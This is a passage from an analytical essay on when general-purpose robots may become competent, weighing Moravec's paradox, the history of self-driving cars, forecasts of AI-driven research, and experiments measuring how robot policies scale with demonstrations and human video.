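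Evolution would have improved those algorithms most for old skills that made a large difference to survival and reproduction, such as seeing and moving. Erdil suggests a rough test for such skills. If the best people are far better than ordinary people with the same amount of training, as in mathematical research, evolution probably hasn't had time to perfect the skill, and AI should master it sooner. He expected software engineering and the reasoning parts of research, including AI research, to be automated well before car repair, plumbing or surgery.

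So far, events have fitted this order. Even Brooks, who is skeptical of language models, wrote in January 2026 that coding assistants had made real progress, while people still do the plumbing. But Erdil gives a second reason for the early success in software: there is abundant code to train on. The two reasons have different implications for robots. If robots mainly lack data, flywheels like Ambi's are a good remedy. If they mainly lack the brain's algorithms, someone has to discover better ones, and AI systems that do research might find them sooner than people would. Erdil thinks both matter, since enough data can make up for worse algorithms. His argument implies that robots will come late, but it doesn't rule out that AI-driven research could help.

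The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox has no predictive value. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (January 2026), he notes that nobody has tested it. A proper test would sample tasks of every kind and compare how hard they are for people and for AI. Researchers instead concentrate on the tasks that interest them, leaving out those that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, and those that seem hopeless for both, such as predicting hit songs. Most of the remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so the paradox appears true because of how researchers chose the tasks.

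This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law, but it is weaker against Erdil's argument. He compares jobs that people already do, and whether AI takes over coding or plumbing first doesn't depend on tasks like noughts and crosses.

Narayanan's better evidence is computer vision. People used to cite it as an example of Moravec's paradox, until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. Most of the scientific ideas had existed since the 1980s, but researchers had not yet thought of running them on graphics chips. He warns that robotics could have a similar breakthrough tomorrow, and that the paradox offers false comfort to anyone worried about jobs. Yet for most of the 24 years between Moravec's book and that breakthrough, a person who trusted the paradox would have been right about vision. They could not have learned from it when the difficulty would end, which is what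 people now want to know about robots.

Levine told Patel that if you know one thing about robotics, it should be Moravec's paradox. He used it to explain how a robot could fold a pair of shorts while remembering only the last second. Well-practised movements need little memory, he said, so dexterity should come first and longer memory and planning later. So he accepts that physical skills are unusually hard, but he doesn't share the pessimists' timelines.

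### The self-driving comparison

Narayanan expects even breakthroughs to spread slowly, and both he and Brooks cite self-driving cars as an example. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. He estimates that wide use then typically takes another twenty years or more for software, and longer for hardware.

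In 1987 Brooks attended a talk that showed a car driving itself on a motorway outside Munich. Most people began to see the idea as practical only twenty years later, with the DARPA Urban Challenge of 2007, a US government competition for self-driving cars. Google started its programme in 2009, and in 2012 Brooks rode safely on a highway in one of its cars. By 2017 executives were promising driverless cars within a few years. Brooks collected twenty of their predictions, eighteen of which had deadlines that passed by the end of 2025, and he reports that none has come true.

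General Motors' Cruise was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major US city, San Francisco. GM suspended the service in late 2023 after one of the cars dragged a person whom another vehicle had hit. Waymo's San Francisco service, which Brooks acknowledged in January 2025, came more than 35 years after the Munich talk and about 12 years after Brooks's first ride.

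Waymo has grown quickly since then, though from a small base. Estimates from August 2025 put its fleet at about 1,800 cars in five cities, and it promised to add five more cities in 2026. Brooks reports that it now has a licence for about 4,000 cars in San Francisco alone, still a tiny fraction of the city's cars. But in May 2026 it pulled back from motorway driving after several safety incidents.

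The cars also need some human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars came to about 7,000 dark traffic lights. They can treat these as stop signs, but they sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

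Patel suggested to Levine that an impressive household robot might appear in five years but then take another ten to become as dependable as a Waymo. Levine replied that self-driving cars had started from a worse position. In 2009 engineers could build a perception system that worked in a demonstration but failed when conditions changed, and today's systems cope with change much better. Modern models also have some common sense. They can look at a sign for a slippery floor and guess what might happen to someone who walks across it, which no self-driving car could do in 2009. Most household mistakes also do little harm, unlike a car's.

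He added that this doesn't make manipulation easier than driving, and he considers it much harder in some ways. Brooks makes the same point by comparing a driver's three controls (steering, power and braking) with the about 80 joints that a humanoid has to coordinate.

Better perception may also help less than Levine suggests. Waymo's engineers have had deep learning for most of the time since Brooks's ride in 2012, and the service still took about 12 years. Self-driving cars are also proving slow to acquire common sense. In November 2025 Brooks had to stand in the way of a Waymo three times to stop it squeezing past a lorry outside his house, apparently failing to recognise the load hanging off the lorry's back. He says a human driver would have understood the situation and turned round.

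A better reason for optimism is that a robot's mistakes often do little harm, so a company can put it to work long before it is perfect. A laundromat can sell neatly folded clothes even if the robot fumbled some of them first, whereas a taxi has to be safe on its first trip without a driver. But this only explains why robots might start work sooner, and Levine's five-year estimate was for a housekeeper that runs the home alone. Some of that work involves hot pans, stairs and small children. Levine acknowledged that some manipulation is safety-critical, and said robots would have to use common sense to avoid mistakes too serious to learn from by making them. He did not say how long it would take to make robots that reliable, which is the part that took self-driving cars the longest.

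## The view that AI-driven research will solve robotics first

Levine did not say how long it would take to make a household robot dependable. Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then solve robotics much faster than human roboticists could. They can accept most of what Goldberg and Brooks say about the pace of robotics so far, because they don't think human researchers will determine that pace for much longer.

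### Which work AI automates first

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which they describe as a rough research note, gives three reasons to expect AI to automate cognitive work before physical work. The cognitive tasks that matter most, such as those in AI research, are less varied than physical tasks. Data on physical tasks is also expensive to gather, whereas people already record much of their cognitive work in documents and meeting notes and could capture more by recording their screens. Finally, cognitive work happens entirely on computers, which avoids the complications of the physical world.

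The point about variety compares one office job, AI research, with all manual work, including roofing, nursing and car repair. But robots can also start with a single job. Ambi's machines already sort parcels, so physical automation of narrow tasks in prepared places is well under way without automated AI research. The argument is stronger for household robots, and strongest for robots that could do most manual jobs.

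The speed of testing may matter more. An AI system can test an idea about AI by running a program, and with enough chips it can run thousands of programs at once. Robots can gather experience only in real time, as a researcher notes in *Teaching robots*, an article from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Using more robots helps, but somebody has to build and maintain them and clean up after their failures.

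Davidson and Hadshar also compare rates of improvement. The computation a dollar of AI chips provides doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. They guess that robot technology doubles in efficiency "perhaps every 1-4 years". The gains from chips and algorithms multiply, giving at least a 64-fold improvement over four years, compared with twofold to 16-fold for robots.

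These figures are weak evidence of when robots will become competent. The range for robots comes from Goldman Sachs estimates of how quickly they are getting cheaper, which was 40% a year recently and 15–20% a year in an earlier forecast, but a lower price doesn't make a robot more capable. Robot policies also run on AI chips and borrow algorithms from language models, so robots benefit from some of the faster progress. Forethought mainly uses the rates to argue that an industrial explosion would be slower than an intelligence explosion, and they are better evidence for that than for which would start first.

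### Robots in two forecasts of an intelligence explosion

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called "Situational Awareness". One of them, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, describes an AI researcher's job as reading the literature, coming up with an idea, running an experiment, interpreting the result and repeating, none of which requires a body. He thought that continuing current trends could be enough to produce AI systems as good at this job as the best people by the end of 2027.

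He then estimates how many such researchers the world's AI chips could run. He expects tens of millions of chips by 2027, which would produce about a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) an hour at 2024 prices. If a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, that equals the thinking of nearly 200 million people. Setting aside half the chips for experiments leaves roughly 100 million automated researchers, compared with the few hundred human researchers a leading AI company had.

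Yet he expects them to speed up progress in algorithms only about tenfold, because they would not have enough computing power for all their experiments. Algorithms had been getting about three times more efficient each year, so ten years of progress in a single year would make them about 100,000 times more efficient.

Aschenbrenner used to think robotics would hold back AI's effect on the physical world. He changed his mind because he came to believe that robot hardware was "well on its way to being solved" and that the rest was a machine-learning problem. Robots have no equivalent of the internet to learn from, so they need cleverer methods, such as starting from a model already trained on images and text, then adding simulation and reinforcement learning. If people haven't made these methods work by the time AI can do research, he expects AI to get them working. He allows for a delay of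 a few years for research, tests on real robots and building up production.

His list of methods is close to what Levine's team went on to use in π0 and its successors. If methods like these are enough, human researchers may solve robotics themselves. Aschenbrenner allows for that possibility, since he introduces automated roboticists with the words "even if we don't solve it before AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which for him means AI at about human level).

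Aschenbrenner estimates that increasing the AI research workforce by a factor of several hundred thousand would speed up progress tenfold, because experiments are the scarce resource. They would be scarcer still in robotics, where many experiments need working robots as well as chips. He argues that better AI researchers would waste fewer experiments. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative tests could cut the computing power most projects need by a factor of three to ten. Automated roboticists could also waste fewer experiments, but nobody knows how many fewer.

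Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* complains more broadly that forecasts of this kind have AI "solve robotics" without specifying what there is to solve. A company can test a better AI researcher entirely inside a computer, but it needs expensive real-world trials to learn whether an automated roboticist has found a better algorithm. So even if AI research speeds up enormously, we can't assume robotics will speed up as much.

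In AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, AI surpasses people at cognitive work first and robots come afterwards. An AI system that outperforms the best human programmers arrives in March 2027, and one that outperforms the best human AI researchers arrives in August. By December, AI is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. During 2028, a superintelligent system directs human workers through their phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build and convert factories, and by the end of the year the factories are producing a million robots a month. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* gives about 2029 as the date by which AI has automated most of the economy.

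In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, superintelligent systems design these robots to be better and cheaper than existing ones, but the scenario doesn't explain how the robots learn to do the work. It does mention two relevant abilities. In September 2027 automated researchers produce a system that needs about 4,000 times as much computation as the human brain to learn the same things, a much smaller gap than before. Its successor can quickly overtake human experts in a new field by studying "easily available materials". That would work for tax law, which has plenty of written material, but there are few recordings of plumbing of the kind a robot policy would normally train on. The scenario therefore needs a system that can learn physical skills from very little practice, or a way to practise without robots.

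Kokotajlo and colleagues could have extended their forecasting method to robotics. For each software milestone, they estimated how long human researchers would need, then shortened the estimate according to how much AI would speed up the work. Suppose human researchers would need another 15 years to build competent robots. If AI made robotics research 30 times faster, the work would take six months, but if real-world trials limited the speed-up to a factor of three, it would take five years. The scenario's robot boom in 2028 depends on a speed-up close to the thirtyfold one.

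In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, explains why software advances so far ahead of robots in it. Sceptics expect some bottlenecks to slow AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, and others to slow the automation of the economy, such as the time it takes to build factories. If both kinds are serious, AI has to automate some of the economy, including chip factories, before it can get much smarter, and this takes decades. In the scenario, AI improves itself mainly through better software, so it can become superintelligent before robots have changed much.

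This order also depends on when AI research takes off. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* puts the takeoff several years later, which gives ordinary robotics time to succeed first. In that scenario, household robots become as reliable and widely adopted between 2028 and 2030 as Waymo was in 2025.

### Four ways around the shortage of robot data

ameliakmichael is more specific about how advanced general-purpose models might avoid the slow work of collecting robot data.

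The most direct approach is for the general model to control the robot itself. Humanoids need a small correction every one to ten milliseconds to stay upright. The model would have to be fast enough to keep up and small enough to run on the robot, or it would have to build simpler controllers for the fast movements and coordinate them. She thinks the general model is more likely to start by making the high-level decisions and having a vision-language-action model carry them out. A start-up called Waddle Labs is trying this with coding agents, though she doesn't know how well it works.

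This arrangement would help with errors of judgement, such as Levine's robot putting away a plate it had dropped on the floor. But it would still need another model that had learned the dexterity to pick up the plate. Controlling the robot directly would be a much bigger step. A commenter on Inference Magazine's essay argues that AI after a real intelligence explosion should at least be able to pilot robots as well as human teleoperators do.

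Alternatively, a general model could build accurate simulations for robots to practise in. A company that ran 10,000 simulated robots for eight hours would collect about nine years of experience. Today's simulators get things like friction wrong, but an advanced model might work out the missing physics.

For this to work, existing text, video and measurements would have to contain enough information to show how ordinary objects behave. Textbooks give the laws of friction, but how a greasy plate slips in a worn rubber gripper depends on the particular plate, grease and gripper. The simulation might not need exact values, because a policy trained with many levels of friction could learn to cope with all of them, as long as the simulator got the general behaviour right. Somebody would still have to test the policy on real robots, but testing takes far fewer trials than training.

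Inference Magazine was doubtful about one version of this idea, in which an AI model learns to generate the simulated world from video. Google DeepMind's Genie 2, trained on video-game data, could generate a three-dimensional world from an image and keep it consistent for up to a minute. The magazine found it much easier to imagine larger models of this kind helping with planning and coarse movements than with fine finger control.

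A third possibility is to use the huge amount of existing video of people doing things. Video doesn't directly specify how a robot should move its joints, so companies that train on it generally add teleoperation data and practice on real robots. ameliakmichael found a partial exception in the humanoid company Figure, which reports that it taught a robot to navigate using only video people recorded from their own point of view. But the robot's underlying movements came from teleoperation and simulation, and Figure seems to have had the video made specially.

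An advanced model would have to infer both the person's movements and the forces involved from video, then translate them for a robot with a different hand. Cameras don't record force, as Brooks objects, but they do record some of its effects, such as a sponge flattening or a jar lid suddenly coming loose. A visitor to Physical Intelligence told Scientific American that he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but the robots had learned both tasks from camera images and more demonstrations. People gave those demonstrations by operating the robot, so the recordings included the right joint movements, which ordinary video would not.

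The last possibility is that general models could invent better training methods, from new network designs to something unlike present robot learning. For this to work, much better methods must exist, which seems likely because people learn physical skills from far less experience than robots do. AI must also be able to find those methods without many robot trials, which is uncertain. An automated researcher can compare two methods on recorded data, but that data can't fully show what would have happened if the robot had moved differently.

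ameliakmichael offers these as possibilities, not predictions. She also points out that coding agents are already very useful in many related fields but haven't dramatically sped up robotics, which might be evidence that real-world data is hard to avoid. None of her suggestions strictly depends on recursive self-improvement, either. If human researchers built a general model that could write accurate simulations, robots would benefit just as much as if an AI system had built it.

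### Sufficient is not the same as necessary

If one of these methods works, self-improving AI would be enough to produce competent robots, but people might also have built them without it. Davidson and Hadshar argue only that AI will automate cognitive work first, and Aschenbrenner only that automated researchers would probably solve robotics if people hadn't already done so.

The outcome may not settle whether self-improvement was necessary. If automated researchers produce a competent household robot in 2031, nobody will find out whether human roboticists would have built one by 2045.

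Some reasons for thinking that AI could solve robotics also make it more likely that people could. If hardware is nearly good enough and the remaining problem is software, as Aschenbrenner believes, human researchers are also more likely to succeed. If robots need better hands and years of physical testing, automated researchers would face those obstacles too. Recursive self-improvement is therefore necessary only if the remaining problem is too hard for people to solve in the next few decades, but AI systems could solve it with similar robots and data. An undiscovered method for learning from fewer examples would fit that description better than a missing material or factory.

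### The case for necessity

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about developments in AI, has mentioned the possibility that "robotics proves mostly unsolvable without ASI" (artificial superintelligence). He listed it among the pessimistic assumptions someone would have to combine to forecast low economic growth, and did not argue for it. He thinks superintelligence would overcome nearly all such obstacles, which is again a claim that it would be sufficient, not that it is necessary.

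A serious argument that robotics needs self-improving AI would begin with the shortage of data. Most roboticists expect general-purpose robots to need a dataset comparable to the internet-scale text that made language models possible, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything*. The largest open collection of robot demonstrations contains only 3,500 hours. If companies can't collect enough data in a reasonable time, and present methods can't manage with much less, robots need a new kind of system that learns far more from each example. The argument also depends on the claim that people won't invent this system for decades and that self-improving AI will invent it sooner.

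Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, makes the best case that a new kind of learner is needed. He studies how AI might work if someone reverse-engineered or reinvented the way the brain learns. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random and can learn almost anything. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026), the host gives driving as an example of this kind of learning, since people pick it up from a few hours of lessons rather than a million examples. Byrnes says that language models have shortcomings that will never go away, and that they struggle more the further a task is from anything on the internet, in books or in the specialised data that companies pay for.

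Byrnes is talking about language models, but his criticism may apply even more strongly to robot policies. A household robot constantly meets objects and situations that nobody has recorded, and it has much less training data than a language model. If he is right, adding more demonstrations could keep improving robots at familiar chores without producing one that can run a house.

Byrnes's views give much less support to the final step of the argument. He thinks people might discover brain-like learning, and he worries about what would follow. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes an old scenario in which a small team builds an unimpressive system that improves itself into a superintelligence within days, weeks or months, using very little computing power. Byrnes finds this much more plausible than most AI safety researchers do. Even in that scenario, people build the learner before it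 starts to improve itself, and they might then use it to control robots straight away. Recursive self-improvement would be necessary only if the first version was too crude for that and people couldn't refine it themselves.

Byrnes also gives a reason to doubt that today's kind of AI would find the missing idea. In the discussion under the interview, he argues that a language model can't build up new knowledge indefinitely by training on its own conclusions, because it would lock in its mistakes and then make more. Another commenter replied that the result might be quite different if the model ran experiments and learned from those. This is a good reply for AI research, where experiments on a computer can expose many mistakes. But if Byrnes is right about language models, automated researchers built from them would be bad at the kind of invention the argument depends on, and if he is wrong,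 there is less reason to think that robots need a new kind of learner.

The argument also assumes that people will be slow to improve robots' learning, and history partly supports this assumption. Brooks notes that AI researchers have spent more than 65 years trying to make robot arms and hands manipulate objects. But for most of that time they had no powerful learning methods and little computing power. More recently, Edward Johns's team at Imperial College London taught a robot 1,000 tasks in 24 hours (Koetsier, *Teaching robots like humans*). The robot can learn a task from a single demonstration because the method divides the task into reaching for an object and interacting with it.

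Johns's result shows that people can make robots learn from much less data without AI doing the research for them. It doesn't show that people will solve the whole problem, because learning a task that someone has just demonstrated is much easier than working out what to do in an unfamiliar kitchen. Recursive self-improvement would be necessary only if human researchers' progress stalled before robots became useful in ordinary homes, and stayed stalled for decades.

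## What scaling experiments on robots have measured

Nobody can observe today whether human roboticists will stall in the 2030s. But researchers can measure how much robots gain as their training data grows, and whether those gains are running out. A scaling law is a formula for this, and the usual form is a power law:

error = a × D^(−b) + floor

D is the amount of data, a sets the initial size of the error, and the exponent b determines how fast the error falls. The floor is the error that more data of the same kind can't remove, for example because the gripper hides the object from the camera.

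Suppose a robot fails 20% of its attempts after training on 1,000 demonstrations, b is 0.5 and the floor is zero. Four times as much data multiplies the error by 4^(−0.5), or one half, so training on 4,000 demonstrations reduces the failure rate to 10%. In general, halving the error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, which is 4 times as much when b is 0.5, 32 times when b is 0.2 and 1,024 times when b is 0.1.

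A floor on the failure rate makes this harder. If 5 of the 20 percentage points are failures that no amount of data would remove, only the other 15 can shrink. Lowering the total to 10% then means cutting those 15 points to 5, a third of their size, which takes nine times as much data instead of four times.

The exponent matters even more for reliability. Going from 90% success to 99% means removing nine failures out of ten. If the failure rate has no floor, this takes 100 times as much data when b is 0.5, but 100,000 times as much when b is 0.2. A robot could therefore keep improving with more data and still be far from dependable.

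### More places or more repetitions

What D counts also matters. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, separated three things that usually grow together: the number of places in the training data, the number of objects, and the number of demonstrations. They collected more than 40,000 demonstrations using hand-held grippers with cameras, which people could carry from place to place without a robot. They then ran more than 15,000 trials on a real robot arm.

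Most of the work used two tasks. In one, the robot picked up a capped bottle, tipped it over a mug as if to pour, and set it down on a coaster. In the other, it put a computer mouse on a mouse pad, facing forwards.

For the main experiment, the team recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each. They trained 21 policies on different subsets, from a single place up to all 32, and tested every policy 40 times with new objects in eight new places. Testers gave up to three points for each step of the task, and the error was the share of points the robot missed. The team shuffled the policies so testers didn't know which one they were scoring.

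Two further experiments varied only the objects or only the places. The error fell roughly as a power law in all three, with these exponents:

| What grew | Bottle and mug | Computer mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Objects, in one place | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Places, with one object | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Places and objects together | 0.58 | 0.68 |

These are high exponents. Halving the error took between 2.3 and 4.4 times as many objects or places.

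Repeating demonstrations in the same places helped much less. In a separate test with 16 places and 64 objects, the bottle policy scored 0.78 out of 1 after 800 demonstrations and 0.73 after 6,400. In the main experiment, the mouse policy's raw score was 0.39 with about 450 demonstrations from four places and 0.85 with about the same number spread across 32 places.

Lin and colleagues therefore recommend collecting about 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places. To test this, four people spent an afternoon recording demonstrations of two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. The resulting policies succeeded 87.5% and 90% of the time in places that were not in the training data. This is good evidence for Levine's view that a company can add simple tasks cheaply, without new research.

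Getting well beyond 90% would take much more data. The fitted formula predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, each with its own object, on the mouse task and about 3,200 on the bottle task. Lin and colleagues did not test these predictions, and they fitted each curve to only six points, too few to estimate how much error would remain however many places were added. If that remaining error were 0.02, the score could never rise above 0.98, let alone reach 0.99.

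Each policy also did only one task. Lin and colleagues did not study transfer to new tasks because they thought it would require data from thousands of tasks. Collecting data for two tasks took four people an afternoon, so a thousand tasks would take about 2,000 person-afternoons, which a well-funded company could easily afford. But this would produce a thousand narrow policies that each work about nine times out of ten, and a housekeeper also has to handle tasks outside that thousand.

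The policies began with a vision model that other researchers had trained on ordinary images. Replacing it with an untrained network of the same size cut the bottle score from 0.90 to 0.03. Using larger versions of the vision model raised the score from 0.66 to 0.81 and then to 0.90, but enlarging the part that generates movements did not help. So progress in general AI can carry over to robots, at least through better vision.

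### Combining many small experiments

*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) gives a broader but rougher picture, based on a review of 327 papers on robot models. Only 13% of the papers compared different amounts of data, model sizes or amounts of computing power. For data, Sartor and Thompson fitted a power law with a floor to each suitable experiment, which gave them 131 exponents.

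Sartor and Thompson found a mean exponent of 0.28 and a median of 0.22. At the median, halving the error takes about 24 times as much data, far more than Lin and colleagues found. Part of the difference probably arises because Sartor and Thompson measured data in demonstrations and similar recordings, and extra demonstrations may add little if they come from the same few places.

They also found a mean exponent of 0.39 for tasks that were in the training data and 0.16 for tasks that weren't. Ignoring the floor, halving the error would take about 6 times as much data for the familiar tasks and nearly 90 times as much for the unfamiliar ones. If this difference is real, robots could become excellent at a fixed set of chores long before they could handle the unfamiliar tasks that come up in running a house.

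The data behind it are weak, however. They come from only 15 experiments on familiar tasks and 27 on unfamiliar ones, taken from different papers with different robots. Many experiments tested only three amounts of data. A power law with a floor has three adjustable numbers, so it can usually be made to pass through three points even if the underlying relationship is not a power law. Sartor and Thompson also excluded the 13% of experiments whose exponents did not imply positive but diminishing returns, so any cases where more data made a robot worse would have been left out.

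The range of data was narrow too. In the median experiment, the largest dataset was 10 times the size of the smallest, too small an increase to halve the error even once at the median rate. Across experiments, the best success rates averaged 67%. Using these curves to predict when robots will reach 99% means extending them far beyond what the experiments measured.

Sartor and Thompson compare the robot exponents favorably with the published data exponent for language models, which is only 0.076. But the language exponent describes how well a model predicts text, while the robot exponents describe how often a task fails. A small improvement in predicting text can make a chatbot much more useful, so the lower exponent doesn't mean language is harder to scale.

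### GEN-0 and the size of the model

Most of these experiments used little data by the standards of language models. In November 2025 the robot-model company Generalist AI reported results from 270,000 hours of data, far more than the others used. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* describes models that trained first on different portions of this data and then on 16 sets of test tasks, including building with Lego and packing fast food. Generalist measured how accurately each model predicted the next action in recordings it had not trained on.

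More initial training data lowered this error on all 16 sets of tasks. The company reports that the errors follow a power law, and its formula includes no minimum error. It uses the formula to predict the error on clothes-handling tasks after training on a billion recorded movements.

Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving as they trained on more data, while models with 6 billion and 7 billion kept improving, and the largest did best. The minimum useful size for this dataset therefore seems to be between 1 billion and 6 billion parameters. Generalist AI calls the change a "phase transition", but three sizes are too few to show whether it is sudden or gradual.

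If the result holds, some earlier experiments may have underestimated the value of data because their models were too small to use it. That would strengthen the case for ordinary scaling, since making a model larger doesn't require a new idea. Larger models would also make robots more expensive to run, because they need more computing power to react in time.

Generalist then compared the models on real robots, with evaluators who did not know which model they were watching. Even with only 5.6 hours of recordings of the test tasks, the models with more initial training succeeded more often. But the best results, up to 99% success on some tasks, also required more than 550 hours of recordings of those tasks. A robot given an unfamiliar job in someone's home won't have hundreds of hours of recordings of it.

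These figures come from Generalist's blog post. The company built the dataset, chose the tasks and ran the tests. An outside laboratory would need a similar dataset to repeat the experiment.

### Learning from video of people

Video of people at work could supply much more varied data, because people can record it with a wearable camera and no robot. Researchers call video from the wearer's viewpoint egocentric. Software estimates how the wearer's hands moved, and the policy learns to predict those movements as if the person were another kind of robot.

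The largest experiment of this kind is *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), from a team led by Nvidia. The team trained policies on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of first-person video from homes, shops and workshops. They then trained each policy on a small number of robot demonstrations, usually 100 per task, and tested it on a robot with two human-like hands. The five tasks required finger dexterity. In the hardest, the robot had to draw liquid into a syringe, squirt it into another tube and throw the syringe away.

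The average score rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000. This score gives credit for partial progress (picking up the syringe, for instance, earns 0.1), so 0.71 doesn't mean the robot finished 71% of its attempts. The team trained each policy twice and generally tested each version only ten times per task.

If error is defined as one minus the score, it fell from 0.70 to 0.29 as the amount of video increased twentyfold. That implies an exponent of about 0.3, close to the mean that Sartor and Thompson found. On the same trend, a score of 0.90 would take about 37 times the largest amount of video tested, or roughly 750,000 hours. This is a rough illustration because it uses only the two ends of the curve.

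Zheng and colleagues fitted a formula to a different measurement, the squared error in predicting people's hand movements in new videos:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

The paper describes D as the number of hours, but the formula would then give a negative error above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, in which case the error falls from 0.024 at 1,000 hours to about 0.015 at 20,000.

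Each doubling of the data subtracts the same amount, about 0.002, whereas under a power law it would remove the same fraction. The line fits the five measurements almost perfectly, but it would reach zero at about 3 million hours, so the improvement has to slow down before that point. The measurements don't show where the slowdown would begin.

*Motus2* (2026) reports a similar trend for video recorded with two cameras side by side, which adds information about depth. It covers four amounts of data between 2,000 and 20,000 hours, but the result again concerns predictions of human movements. It is stronger evidence that the trend in video is real than that robots benefit from it.

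Zheng and colleagues also tested how little robot data a policy needed. They added a middle stage of training on 344 tabletop tasks, using about 50 hours of human recordings and 4 hours of robot recordings, with the cameras in matching positions. The policy then learned to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones. Its average success rate was 88%, compared with 55% for unscrewing bottles. Policies trained without the large video dataset failed, as did those trained without the middle stage, so the video reduced the need for robot data but did not remove it.

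The human-like hands may have helped. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, notes that it's still unclear how much of the gain depends on them. The video also helped a robot with three-fingered hands, but their fingers still open and close somewhat like a person's. The method might work less well for suction cups or unusual grippers.

### When a little human video helps

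Physical Intelligence studied the same problem but started with a policy that already had a lot of robot experience. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) gave 14 hours of human recordings to π0.5, a predecessor of π0.7. The recordings came from people who wore cameras while performing four tasks. For each task, they included something missing from the robot data, such as a new home, new objects or a new rule.

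| Task | What only the human video showed | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | A new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | A new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

The egg test is the most interesting because the human recordings taught the robot a new rule for movements it could already make. It knew how to put eggs into cartons but had never had to sort them, so 57% was roughly what it would get by placing them at random.

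Kareer and colleagues then repeated the tests with policies trained on less varied robot data. Adding human video brought no benefit when the policies had none of the usual robot data, or only a quarter of its variety. The gains became substantial at about three quarters of the variety, and grew again when the training included other kinds of robot. Human and robot recordings produced quite different patterns of activity in the network when the robot data had little variety, and these patterns overlapped more as the variety increased. The team thinks this overlap lets the robot use the human examples.

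This is encouraging for a data flywheel, because a company that collects more varied robot data would improve its robots directly and also make human video more useful to them. But human video did not fully replace robot data. On clearing a table, human recordings gave a score of 25%, while recordings from the robot itself gave 65%. On the egg and dresser tasks, the two worked about equally well.

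The people in the recordings repeated the chosen tasks and kept their hands in view, so the videos were much tidier than ordinary footage of someone cooking. The team didn't estimate from the video how tightly people held things, and the robot learned when to open and close its gripper entirely from robot data.

These results seem to conflict with those of Zheng and colleagues, who found large gains without any robot data in the first stage of training. The amount of video may explain the difference. Fourteen hours might be enough to add something new to a policy already trained on robot data, while a policy without that training might need thousands of hours just to learn how hands move. Neither team tested this explanation.

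### A less encouraging result

The best check on these claims is *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by a group led by researchers at Tsinghua University. They kept the robot data fixed at about 350 hours and increased the human video a hundredfold, from about 18 hours to 1,850. They tested a vision-language-action model and a world-action model, which is a robot policy that predicts future video as well as movements.

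On recordings from a real robot, the error in predicting wrist position fell by 20% for the first model and 19% for the second. On recordings from a simulated robot, it fell by 15% and 10%. If the largest of these reductions followed a power law with no lower limit on the error, the exponent would be about 0.05, and halving the error would take more than a million times as much video.

Predictions of how the wrist turned or how the fingers moved did not consistently improve. Yuan and colleagues suspect that software tracks fingers too inaccurately in ordinary video, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments to keep hold of an object. This fits Brooks's objection that video leaves out much of what matters for dexterity. *ACE-Ego-0* (2026) describes a partial remedy, which is to concentrate training on the more reliable estimates of movement. It reports that, with this method,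 1,480 hours of human video improved a policy that also had 4,530 hours of robot and simulation data.

Yuan and colleagues also measured success on simulated kitchen tasks. With the hundredfold increase in video, the vision-language-action model's success rate rose from 38.3% to 43.8%, and the world-action model's from 39.6% to 45.4%. Each model had 240 trials, so the gains were 13 and 14 extra successes. Either gain could be due to chance, although it is somewhat reassuring that both models improved.

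Zheng and colleagues may have found a much larger benefit from video than *EgoStudy* did because they used over ten times as much of it and their tests relied more on the fingers. Their robot probably did learn something about finger movements from the video, since it did poorly on all five tasks when they left those movements out of the video training. Their policies also had no earlier robot training in the scaling test, which left more to learn from the video. The policies in *EgoStudy* always had several hundred hours of robot data, which may already have covered much of what the video showed.

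If that is right, human video is most valuable to companies with little robot data, and the headline exponents would be too optimistic for companies with plenty. Kareer and colleagues' findings suggest the opposite, since experienced policies gained most from human video in their tests. But they chose video that covered specific gaps in the robot data, while Yuan and colleagues added a general mixture. A company may gain more from 14 hours of video recorded to fill such gaps than from another thousand hours of whatever is available.

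The *EgoStudy* experiments also support the earlier finding about variety. Policies trained on video from a single source had 2.8 to 5.7 times the wrist error of policies trained on a similar amount of video from several sources. The researchers caution that the robot data also differed in this comparison, so variety in the video may not account for the whole difference.

### From predicted movements to finished tasks

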